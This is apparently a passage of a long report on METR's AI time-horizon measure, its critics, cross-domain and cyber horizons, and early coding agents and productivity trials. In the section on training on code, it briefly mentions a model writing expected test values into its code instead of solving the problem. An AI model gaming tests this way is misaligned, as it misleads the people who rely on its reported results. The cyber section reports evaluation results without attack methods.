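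For the models in the paper, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, as in the compounding calculation for 100-step tasks, it would be only about three times as long. The larger ratio suggests that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, reports a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

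Part of the gap may also come from the way the curve is fitted. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, and The Decoder took this to mean that the model's advantage lay mainly in longer tasks. In a METR note on the measure's limitations (2026), Thomas Kwa warned that the two horizons are not independent, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. An agent that improves on very hard tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on easy ones. In a later analysis, METR (2026) found that the fit is also very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. Reasonable alternative fits lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

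In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether giving each model its own slope improves predictions. They fitted curves to part of METR's data and used them to predict the rest. A single slope shared by all models did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. This casts doubt on any conclusion that depends on one model's curve being flatter than another's, including the idea that Opus 4.5 was no more reliable than its predecessors.

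### The trend as first reported

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's 50% horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. In the first version of the paper, they found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. To get the interval, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random samples of the task families, tasks and attempts. The revised paper adds newer models and gives a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. Over those six years, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80% success, horizons were much shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

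The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's measured horizon is higher, and the trend line moves up without becoming steeper. Even a tenfold error in all the horizons is just over three doublings, which would shift the date of reaching any given horizon by about two years.

The length of task that agents could complete may have begun growing faster in 2024. The result for o3 was significantly above the long-run trend, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a faster trend based on only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. *AI 2027* relied on this faster trend. METR's announcement gave a wide range of one to four doublings a year.

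To see what had improved, the team read 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up or submitted unchecked work in 16 cases, twice as many as GPT-4, perhaps because its failures came from harder tasks. The drop in repeated errors fits the idea that agents extend their horizons partly by recovering from mistakes, as well as by making fewer.

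### Three checks against more realistic work

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks were tidier than most real work. They listed 16 factors that make a task messy, such as a changing environment, a limited resource, an unclear scoring rule or the need to coordinate in real time, and counted how many applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task. The average was 3.2. For tasks of equal length, each additional factor lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But messiness did not slow progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier half and the cleaner half.

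This is good evidence that moderate messiness did not slow the trend. It is weaker evidence about very messy work, because no task in the suite had more than eight messiness factors, and the team estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Messiness can also affect people and agents differently. In one task the solver had to find a fact in a collection of documents. When METR gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the instructions, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the name given in the instructions, which did not quite match the file name, and then guessed.

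As a second check, the team applied its method to SWE-bench Verified and found a much shorter doubling time of about 70 days. It attributes some of the difference to the benchmark's human times, which are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners, who had no such preparation, needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four repairs labelled as taking under 15 minutes. If the easiest tasks take much longer than labelled, the measured horizons of weaker models are too short and later progress looks too fast. Claude 3 Opus, for example, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified.

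The third check shows how much faster people work on a project they already know. METR took five recent problems from one of its own code repositories, split one of them in two, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The staff who maintained the code had solved the problems 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. The simplest task for the staff, adding comments to ten files, took them under five minutes and a contractor 93. The three models failed it in about 30 attempts, although o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes and should have found a true five-minute task easy. The contractors' times predicted the models' results much better than the staff's times did. With so few problems, all from one repository, the exact ratio means little, but the result explains why METR compares its two-hour tasks with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, rather than by someone who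 knows the project.

### What the number does not mean

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person would need to complete it. It is often mistaken for the time an agent can work on its own, but agents that succeed are usually several times faster than a person. A developer also cannot produce a long horizon by giving an agent many short jobs. METR explains that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide them up. By a long task, METR means work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

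A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do every two-hour job. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be many times shorter. Even within software, the time a task takes a human is not always a good guide to how hard it is for a model. SWE-Lancer is OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours they take. Kwa wrote in a note for METR that price did not correlate with a model's success rate on the benchmark, and that he did not know why.

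An agent may be unreliable even on tasks shorter than its time horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR cannot measure horizons at success rates that high. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

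### Objections to the design

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. But the messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the low score partly reflects their length. METR found that both halves improved at a similar rate, which supports the measured growth rate but doesn't show how much real work an agent with a given horizon can do. Kwa accepts that his tasks probably make the models look more capable than they are, because developers train them heavily on work that a program can score.

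Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, and of the 35 task families he could match to METR's suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. METR later analysed a revised suite, estimated that about 15% of it was publicly available, and reported that models typically performed similarly on public and private tasks. This is evidence against widespread memorisation, although a private task could still have a solution online.

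Witkin's most serious criticism concerns the baseliners. The HCAST team had 140 people make 563 attempts, and recruited them mainly through the professional contacts of METR's staff. After METR discarded the failures, about three timings remained for each task. Witkin thinks the group is so small and unrepresentative that it is useless for estimating how long software engineers in general would take. He has a point about the level of the horizon, which Kwa himself says could change by more than a quarter under different reasonable conventions for human times. The trend is much less sensitive to the timings. If every human time were double the true value, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the growth rate unchanged. Kwa adds that random errors in the timings made little difference when the team simulated them, and that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length,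 which is far larger than most plausible biases. He concedes a point made by his colleague Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

Witkin's objection to the pay is weaker. Baseliners received $50 to $100 an hour, which he says rewarded them for working slowly. But they also received bonuses for quick success, and Kwa and colleagues noticed that contractors had reason to guess or give up early and move on to a task they were more likely to complete. Often more than half of the attempts at a longer task failed. Because METR counts only the successes, which tend to be the faster attempts, it probably underestimates the length of these tasks and therefore the models' horizons. When the team applied its formula to the baseliners, their horizon was only about an hour and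 a half, although METR would pay them for up to eight hours per task.

The criticism that the suite has too few long tasks is harder to answer. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the results people argued about in 2025 rested on only 14 prompts. Because the topics are public, a company could also improve its result, even by accident, by training on similar material. Kwa agrees that the suite had too few tasks longer than two hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR has since enlarged the suite, but long tasks are expensive. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that timing a 160-hour task just once would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

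More fundamentally, each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the models' results and compared it with human time. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because human times are a poor guide to difficulty in this range. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, METR's staff saw that people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and o1 of about 39, so most of the growth between early 2023 and the end of 2024 was in the range where doublings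 were easiest.

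## Why coding was expected to improve first, and whether it did

METR built its original suite almost entirely from software and research tasks, so its results don't show whether agents improved at coding sooner than at other work. Kokotajlo, Alexander and their colleagues expected agents to improve at coding first. Some of the reasons concern how easily developers can train models on code, and would apply to any field where answers are easy to check. Others are specific to coding and concern what AI companies and their customers want.

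### What makes code easy to train on

In the 2025 interview with Douglas and Bricken, Patel asked why models had got so much better at software engineering than at everything else. Douglas answered that software is "very verifiable", and Bricken added that you can check whether code runs, compiles, and passes its tests. Essays have no equivalent checks because judging them takes taste. Douglas thinks people are quite bad at judging which of two answers is better and are swayed by things like length. He expected AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-worthy novel, because scientific work contains more steps that someone can check.

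Tests can mislead a trainer, because, as Douglas said, a model that finds a test in a project's cached files may write the expected values into its code instead of solving the problem. But tests take few resources to run, and software has other advantages for training. The trainer can start hundreds of copies of a project, let the model damage them and then restore the original, which would be impossible with a hospital ward. Public repositories supply text for pretraining and raw material for tasks. Programmers also divide large jobs into pieces that they can write and test separately, so an agent that is reliable only on short tasks can still be useful, as Agent-1 is in *AI 2027*.

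Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, to ask what the AI was trained to do, leads to a similar expectation. He brought it up when Patel asked why models that had read so much had not made discoveries by connecting what they knew. Kokotajlo said that pretraining gives a model little incentive to look for such connections, and that an environment for training it to make new scientific discoveries would be "really gnarly" to set up. When Patel suggested that this was a reason to expect slower progress, Kokotajlo replied that in his scenario the companies first improve their coding agents until they have more or less solved coding. In the first half of 2027 of that scenario, the agents still lack research taste and perhaps organisational skills, but they do routine programming so fast that the company closes those gaps sooner than it otherwise would.

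### Why companies wanted coders first

Alexander told Patel that the strategic reason was that "we think coding is what starts the intelligence explosion". The group cared more about when AI could write code well enough to speed up AI research than about when it would master the last few skills unique to humans. They expected much faster research to then give AI those remaining skills. Alexander thought companies were working towards this partly on purpose and partly by accident.

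In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Kokotajlo said that companies planned to automate AI research first, "rather than, say, lawyering". He expected most people elsewhere to be doing their jobs much as before when AIs inside the companies became superintelligent. He had also told Patel that AI research experiments run on a company's own servers, so agents could learn from the results without waiting for the outside world.

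Douglas, who worked at one of these companies, told Patel that every part of building a model is a best effort under severe time pressure, with too few people for the work. Coding was already very valuable, and it was somewhat easier to make progress on than computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs and websites through the screen. It therefore made sense to assign the next employee to coding, especially as he thought a model's value rises steeply when it gets close to solving a field.

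He also admitted that researchers prefer to work on abilities they admire in themselves. They respect a model that beats them at AIME, a mathematics competition, but do not much care whether it builds a better spreadsheet. He thought this was why mathematics and competitive programming had come first.

On this account, coding leads partly because so many people work on it, and other fields should catch up when companies focus on them. Douglas saw nothing fundamentally different about computer use, because models can already see a screen, locate objects on it and reason about them, and the work is only "slightly harder" to turn into a feedback loop. Patel wondered whether computer use was instead at the stage language models had reached in 2007, when researchers trained a simple one on two trillion tokens but the methods that made such models useful were still many years away. Douglas predicted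 that by May 2026 an agent would be able to apply three effects in succession to a photograph in Photoshop, and that flight booking would be solved. He did not expect people to be able to trust an agent with their taxes by then.

### Erdil's objection: no trend in general agency

Ege Erdil doubted that progress in coding was a guide to progress in agency. In early 2025 he debated AI forecasts with Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, in the organization's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Erdil accepted that in about five years models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in the world at competitive programming. He saw no comparable progress in agency, by which he meant making a plan, carrying it out, adapting it when circumstances change, and doing simple things competently. Models were improving at these, but he could find no clear trend to extrapolate.

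His main example was Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. The model had been trained on many guides to the game and could probably have told a stuck player what to do, but it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Barnett had seen the same gap in Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent, which got stuck in loops on web pages that a chatbot could probably have explained how to navigate.

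A longer memory would not necessarily help. Erdil described two short puzzles that Colin Fraser, who studies the limitations of language models, set in a simple command-line environment.

1. One of 16 numbered files contains a password, and the rest are empty. Opening a file costs a dollar. If a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random until they happened on it.
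2. One of ten files, chosen at random, contains a password worth $3, and opening a file again costs a dollar. Finding the password takes about five attempts on average, so the best choice is not to play. The models usually played and lost money.

Erdil also had a theoretical reason to expect agency to be hard, related to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for computers. People differ enormously at chess, and it took roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency to bring chess programs from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion. This suggests that evolution never optimised humans for chess, which left a lot of room for machines to overtake them. Nearly everyone can run an errand or assemble furniture, which suggests that evolution did optimise humans for those abilities and that they will be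 difficult for machines to match. Erdil called this a tendency with counterexamples. It is a reason for caution, but it can't be used to estimate how long a particular skill will take.

Barnett answered that AI had succeeded in one supposedly hard field after another: game playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. With only a few fields left, he argued, agency might be next. Erdil replied that those successes had come with an increase in computing power of about nine orders of magnitude, which companies could not repeat. He expected another breakthrough of similar size before 2030, but guessed that it would not be in agency. He said a clear and rapid trend on an agency benchmark he could trust would change his mind, and that he would be even more impressed if models began to play unfamiliar games competently.

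METR's time-horizon trend, published at about the same time, met part of Erdil's condition, because its longer tasks require an agent to plan, use tools and recover from errors. However, Erdil's complaint was about work other than software. Kokotajlo's group agreed with him about the weakness, since Agent-1 in their scenario is poor at unfamiliar video games, but disagreed about how much it matters. Erdil was thinking of the abilities people need in most jobs, whereas the scenario requires only that agents become good enough at one kind of work to speed up AI research.

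### Patel's objection: one skill at a time

Patel (2025) raised a different objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observed that a supply chain of companies now built environments to teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. People do not rehearse every program they might use before they start work. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves too, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

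He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the billions of dollars spent on experts' questions and worked answers to the era of expert systems, when specialists tried to write their knowledge directly into programs. Millidge inferred from the effort required that the models still lacked the core of human learning. If this is right, models code well mainly because they have practised coding so much, and their skill at it is weak evidence that they will do well in the next field.

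Patel had put an early version of this to Douglas and Bricken, asking whether companies faced a decade of building an environment for every skill. Douglas called it a question of efficiency. A company can pay people to design intermediate lessons and rewards, or it can pay for computing power and let the model keep trying until a good final reward guides it to a solution. Bricken thought Patel was underestimating how much teaching people need, since someone opening Photoshop for the first time would probably look for a demonstration. In his view, models might also need more examples because they are still small. He compared a model of two trillion parameters with the 30 to 300 trillion synapses of a human brain, and said that larger models learn from fewer examples.

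In the December essay Patel also answered a reply close to Kokotajlo's view, that companies need the clumsy training only to build an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make AIs learn as people do. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers had failed to solve for most of a century. He added that a company does not need to teach a model to make PowerPoint slides in order to automate AI research. Companies do teach such skills, and he took this as a sign that they expect models to go on learning poorly.

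This inference about the companies' beliefs is weak. A company that expects to automate research in three years still needs revenue until then, and consultants will pay for AI that makes slides. Patel's doubt about the automated researcher is harder to dismiss, because *AI 2027* also treats research taste as a separate ability that coding agents lack.

The other reply is that training a model in a skill once and copying it is more efficient than having every copy learn the skill on the job. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but said that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company or even one day. He recalled a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel argued that humans don't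 need a separate training process for each laboratory's way of preparing slides.

The example is good evidence that training in separate environments will automate most jobs slowly. It is weaker evidence against the expectation that coding would improve first, because an AI company's own research happens in a single workplace with thousands of similar tasks, and the company can afford to build as many environments for that work as it likes.

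### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares coding with other fields. It estimates 50% time horizons on nine existing benchmarks and includes a separate measure for self-driving cars. METR collected published scores and estimates of how long people need for each task, rather than running the benchmarks again. It then fitted the same kind of logistic curve as in the original paper, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

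For some benchmarks, METR had results for individual questions or for easy, medium and hard groups, so it could estimate both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For others, including OSWorld, it had only one overall score per agent, which is not enough to estimate both. It therefore used the average slope from its own task suite, where each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

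OSWorld is a simple example of the calculation. According to the essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, the median task takes people about 112 seconds, and the best systems at the time completed a little over 40% of the tasks.

1. People succeed on about 72% of the tasks. METR divides human times by this success rate to allow for the failures, which turns 112 seconds into 155.
2. Suppose every task were that long. An agent that completes 40% has odds of success of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.
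3. Reaching even odds requires multiplying this by 1.5. Halving the length multiplies the odds by 1.8, so the tasks must be about 0.68 of a halving shorter.
4. The 50% horizon is therefore 155 × 2^−0.68, or about 97 seconds.

METR used the full spread of task lengths, but the example shows that the estimate depends heavily on the human times and the borrowed slope. When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the results were within a factor of two of the original estimates and usually within 25%.

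The table gives METR's results for the best models of early 2025.

| Field | Benchmarks | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Competitive programming, mathematics, science questions | LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning | Similar to the other benchmarks |
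| Self-driving | Tesla's driver-assistance system | Not comparable (based on time between failures) | About 20 months |

Coding horizons were therefore much longer than computer-use horizons, but they weren't growing faster. At one doubling every four months, a 50-fold gap takes just under two years to close, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. Coding was not ahead of mathematics or science questions in either horizon length or growth rate. Horizons on the Mock AIME, a set of competition-style problems, doubled about every three months, somewhat faster than on METR's software tasks. Self-driving was the only domain where horizons grew much more slowly.

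The result for computer use also bears on Erdil's objection, because it shows rapid improvement in something closer to ordinary agency. But it rests on short tasks, and estimates of how long those tasks take humans are uncertain. METR had few benchmarks with short horizons, and it could not say whether the fields they cover would catch up with the others or stagnate.

Inaccurate clicking explains part of the gap, and the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of failed examples to it. But agents had similarly short time horizons on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure as text, so trouble locating things on the screen cannot be the whole explanation.

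More recent figures for computer use are patchy. On OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, the best agent reportedly completed 20.6% of tasks in full in June 2026. Companies' later scores include partial credit, so they are not comparable with that figure. Taken at face value, the 20.6% result suggests that computer use was far from solved a month after the date Douglas had given Patel, although many of the tasks may be harder than booking a flight. It does not show whether the gap with coding had narrowed, because OSWorld 2.0 uses a new set of tasks and its scores cannot be compared with earlier ones.

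All of these comparisons depend on rough estimates of human time. Thomas Kwa of METR, who had taken the real AIME four times, estimated how long a candidate should spend on each of the Mock AIME's 15 questions. He also timed himself on some of the MATH problems. METR considers the result from any one benchmark fairly noisy and trusts the overall pattern more.

In some fields the measure does not work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. This figure is a poor measure of ability, because a question about a long film may take no more steps to answer than one about a short clip.

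### Cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks time horizons for hacking separately. It published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, for example by working out how a program operates without its source code. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports the horizon at 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare older and newer models. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

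In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, or nearly tripled each year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks at 80% success over a similar period, so software and hacking were improving at about the same rate.

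Two models then exceeded both of AISI's trends. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated at eight hours or more, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. Because these results were so close to perfect, AISI could hardly put an upper limit on the models' time horizons, and it did not know whether the results reflected a faster trend or an isolated jump.

The models also did well on longer exercises outside the suite. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Nobody was defending either network, so these results do not show how the model would do against a security team.

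### Coding, or whatever is easy to check?

Hacking is too closely related to programming to help separate the two explanations. A model that writes good code should also be good at finding faults in it, and it is usually obvious whether an attack worked. Mathematics and science questions are more informative because they involve little or no software engineering but have answers that a program can check. Models' time horizons on these questions were as long as those for coding. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also gave mathematics and code as examples of work that can be checked automatically.

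Whether a task is easy to verify therefore fits the pattern better than whether it involves coding, but it does not explain everything. OSWorld's tasks are also scored automatically, yet agents were still much worse at them in early 2025. Douglas's account explains some of this difference: companies had put less effort into computer use, which was also somewhat harder to turn into large-scale practice for agents.

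Self-driving suggests that practice also has to be easy to repeat, as well as easy to score. A collision is easy to recognise, but a developer cannot send a real car down the same street a thousand times in an afternoon and reset everything after each mistake. This may be one reason driving improved so slowly, although a car also has to meet a much higher standard of reliability than a coding agent whose work someone will review.

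METR points out that nearly all benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning to improve models' performance on them. Nine benchmarks of this kind cannot measure how fast models improve at work that is hard to check, which is where the idea most needs testing. They also include almost none of the skills required for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

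Companies are trying to make more kinds of work checkable. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes training environments based on office software such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Developers can combine these with a code editor so that, for example, a simulated colleague asks for a change halfway through a programming task. This can teach an agent to cope with interruptions, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good response, and that judgment is much harder to automate for a manager's work than for a program with tests.

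## 2025: the first agents and the first results

Companies launched both general computer-using agents and coding agents in the first half of 2025, so by the end of the year there was some evidence beyond benchmark results about which kind people found useful.

### Assistants and coding agents

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. It clicked and typed in a web browser and could carry out simple errands, although it sometimes got stuck in the loops that Barnett had noticed. In July the company released a successor, ChatGPT agent, with an animation of the agent booking a trip on Expedia. AI 2027 had described a similar advertisement for ordering a burrito and predicted that few people would adopt such products. In its review of its 2025 predictions, the AI Futures Project judged both points correct. But AI 2027 had also forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, and the best agents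 earlier that year completed little more than 40% of the tasks.

Coding agents found customers much faster. Anthropic launched Claude Code and OpenAI launched Codex in the first half of 2025. By September, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. By February 2026, it was writing about 4% of all code changes recorded on GitHub, according to METR (2026).

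These agents often left work unfinished. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reported preliminary evidence on agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked without help on large software projects. The agents could often write the core of a requested change, but typically left out documentation and important tests, or broke the project's style rules. OpenAI also acknowledged in November that complicated rewrites and long sessions in Codex had failed when the record of the work exceeded the amount of text the model could read at once.

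GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, had a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, so it was unreliable on tasks of about that length. The AI Futures Project thinks GPT-5 is probably built on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If so, much of the progress between the two models came from later stages of training, as Kokotajlo's idea about agency training would suggest.

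### A randomised trial of AI coding tools

Strong sales show that programmers liked the tools, but not that the tools saved them time. Becker and colleagues at METR tested for time savings in a randomised trial between February and June 2025 and published the results in July.

They recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed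 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and a task took two hours on average.

The developers listed the tasks before the coin toss, so AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. Earlier field experiments had found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output by lines of code or submitted changes, which can increase without more work getting done.

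The trial measured the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Becker and colleagues estimated that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The difference in the raw data was 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, and the team corrected for this using the developers' own time forecasts.

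The developers did not notice the slowdown. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, and after the trial they believed they had needed 80. They actually needed 119. Experts in economics and machine learning who read a description of the trial beforehand predicted 61 and 62 minutes, respectively.

Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write instructions, wait for the model and check its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

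There is better evidence that the developers slowed down partly because they knew their projects well than because they were new to the tools. They slowed down more on tasks they knew well, and said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and the team saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

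The slowdown is consistent with METR's time-horizon results. If outsiders needed at least five times as long as the developers, as they did in METR's own code repository, a two-hour task in the trial would take an outsider ten hours or more, far beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of about one hour. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may save a lot of time. Because the trial had only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is also uncertain. The evidence that the developers were wrong to expect a 24% time saving is stronger, because even the favourable end of the confidence interval is a slight slowdown.

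### The models of November 2025

In less than two weeks in November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and its coding version, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI had trained Codex-Max to keep working past its context limit by compaction, which replaces the agent's older working text with a summary. Claude Code already did something similar, and programmers were unsure how much of OpenAI's method was new.

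The blogger and programmer Simon Willison regarded that month as a turning point and collected accounts from others who agreed (Willison, 2026). Paul Ford, a writer and former head of a software firm, said that coding tools had been useful but clumsy before November, but that an agent could now work for a full hour and produce whole websites and apps that were credible, if sometimes flawed. Ford used agents to rebuild his personal website, which he would have paid $25,000 for, and to convert a large dataset, which he would once have charged a client $350,000 for. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, began using them to rewrite scikit-learn, a large machine-learning library, in another programming language. Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

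Benchmark scores rose much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, had scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Codex-Max reached 77.9% and Opus 4.5 about 81%. Willison argues that the models improved a little and crossed a threshold beyond which many harder problems became possible. This is plausible because errors compound over a long task.

METR's trial is a reason to distrust programmers' impressions of their own speed, but a finished program is better evidence. Willison, for example, used Codex with GPT-5.2, a model from December, to translate a program for reading web pages from Python to JavaScript in four and a half hours. The original project had been built against an extensive set of tests, so an agent could check its work as it went. Most of the other examples were new programs, personal projects or rewrites by one person. None required an agent to meet the standards of an old,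 complicated project with other maintainers, as the tasks in METR's trial did. The November models could therefore have been a large advance for this kind of work and a smaller one for the developers METR had studied.

### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

METR had already started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out AI having had no effect.

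METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become less willing to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these. Some developers also found it hard to record their time because they did other work while an agent ran.

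If developers hold back the tasks on which AI would save the most time, the remaining tasks make AI look less useful than it is. METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than the measured one, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the newer models as likely to speed developers up materially. METR's conclusion depends partly on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. They were badly wrong about the average effect in the first trial, so they may be worse at identifying these tasks than METR assumes. Still, a developer who expects a job to take 20 hours by hand and two with AI is probably right that AI will save time.

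Asking people directly gives much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. It asked separately about the speed and value of their work, because AI may help someone very quickly build an interactive chart that they would not otherwise have thought worth building. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in value was a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question.

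Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups did different work, and speed is not the same as value, but the contrast is a reason to treat the estimates with caution. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

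### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

The 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. In the survey for the end of the year, the median forecaster expected 88%, but the best result was about 81%.

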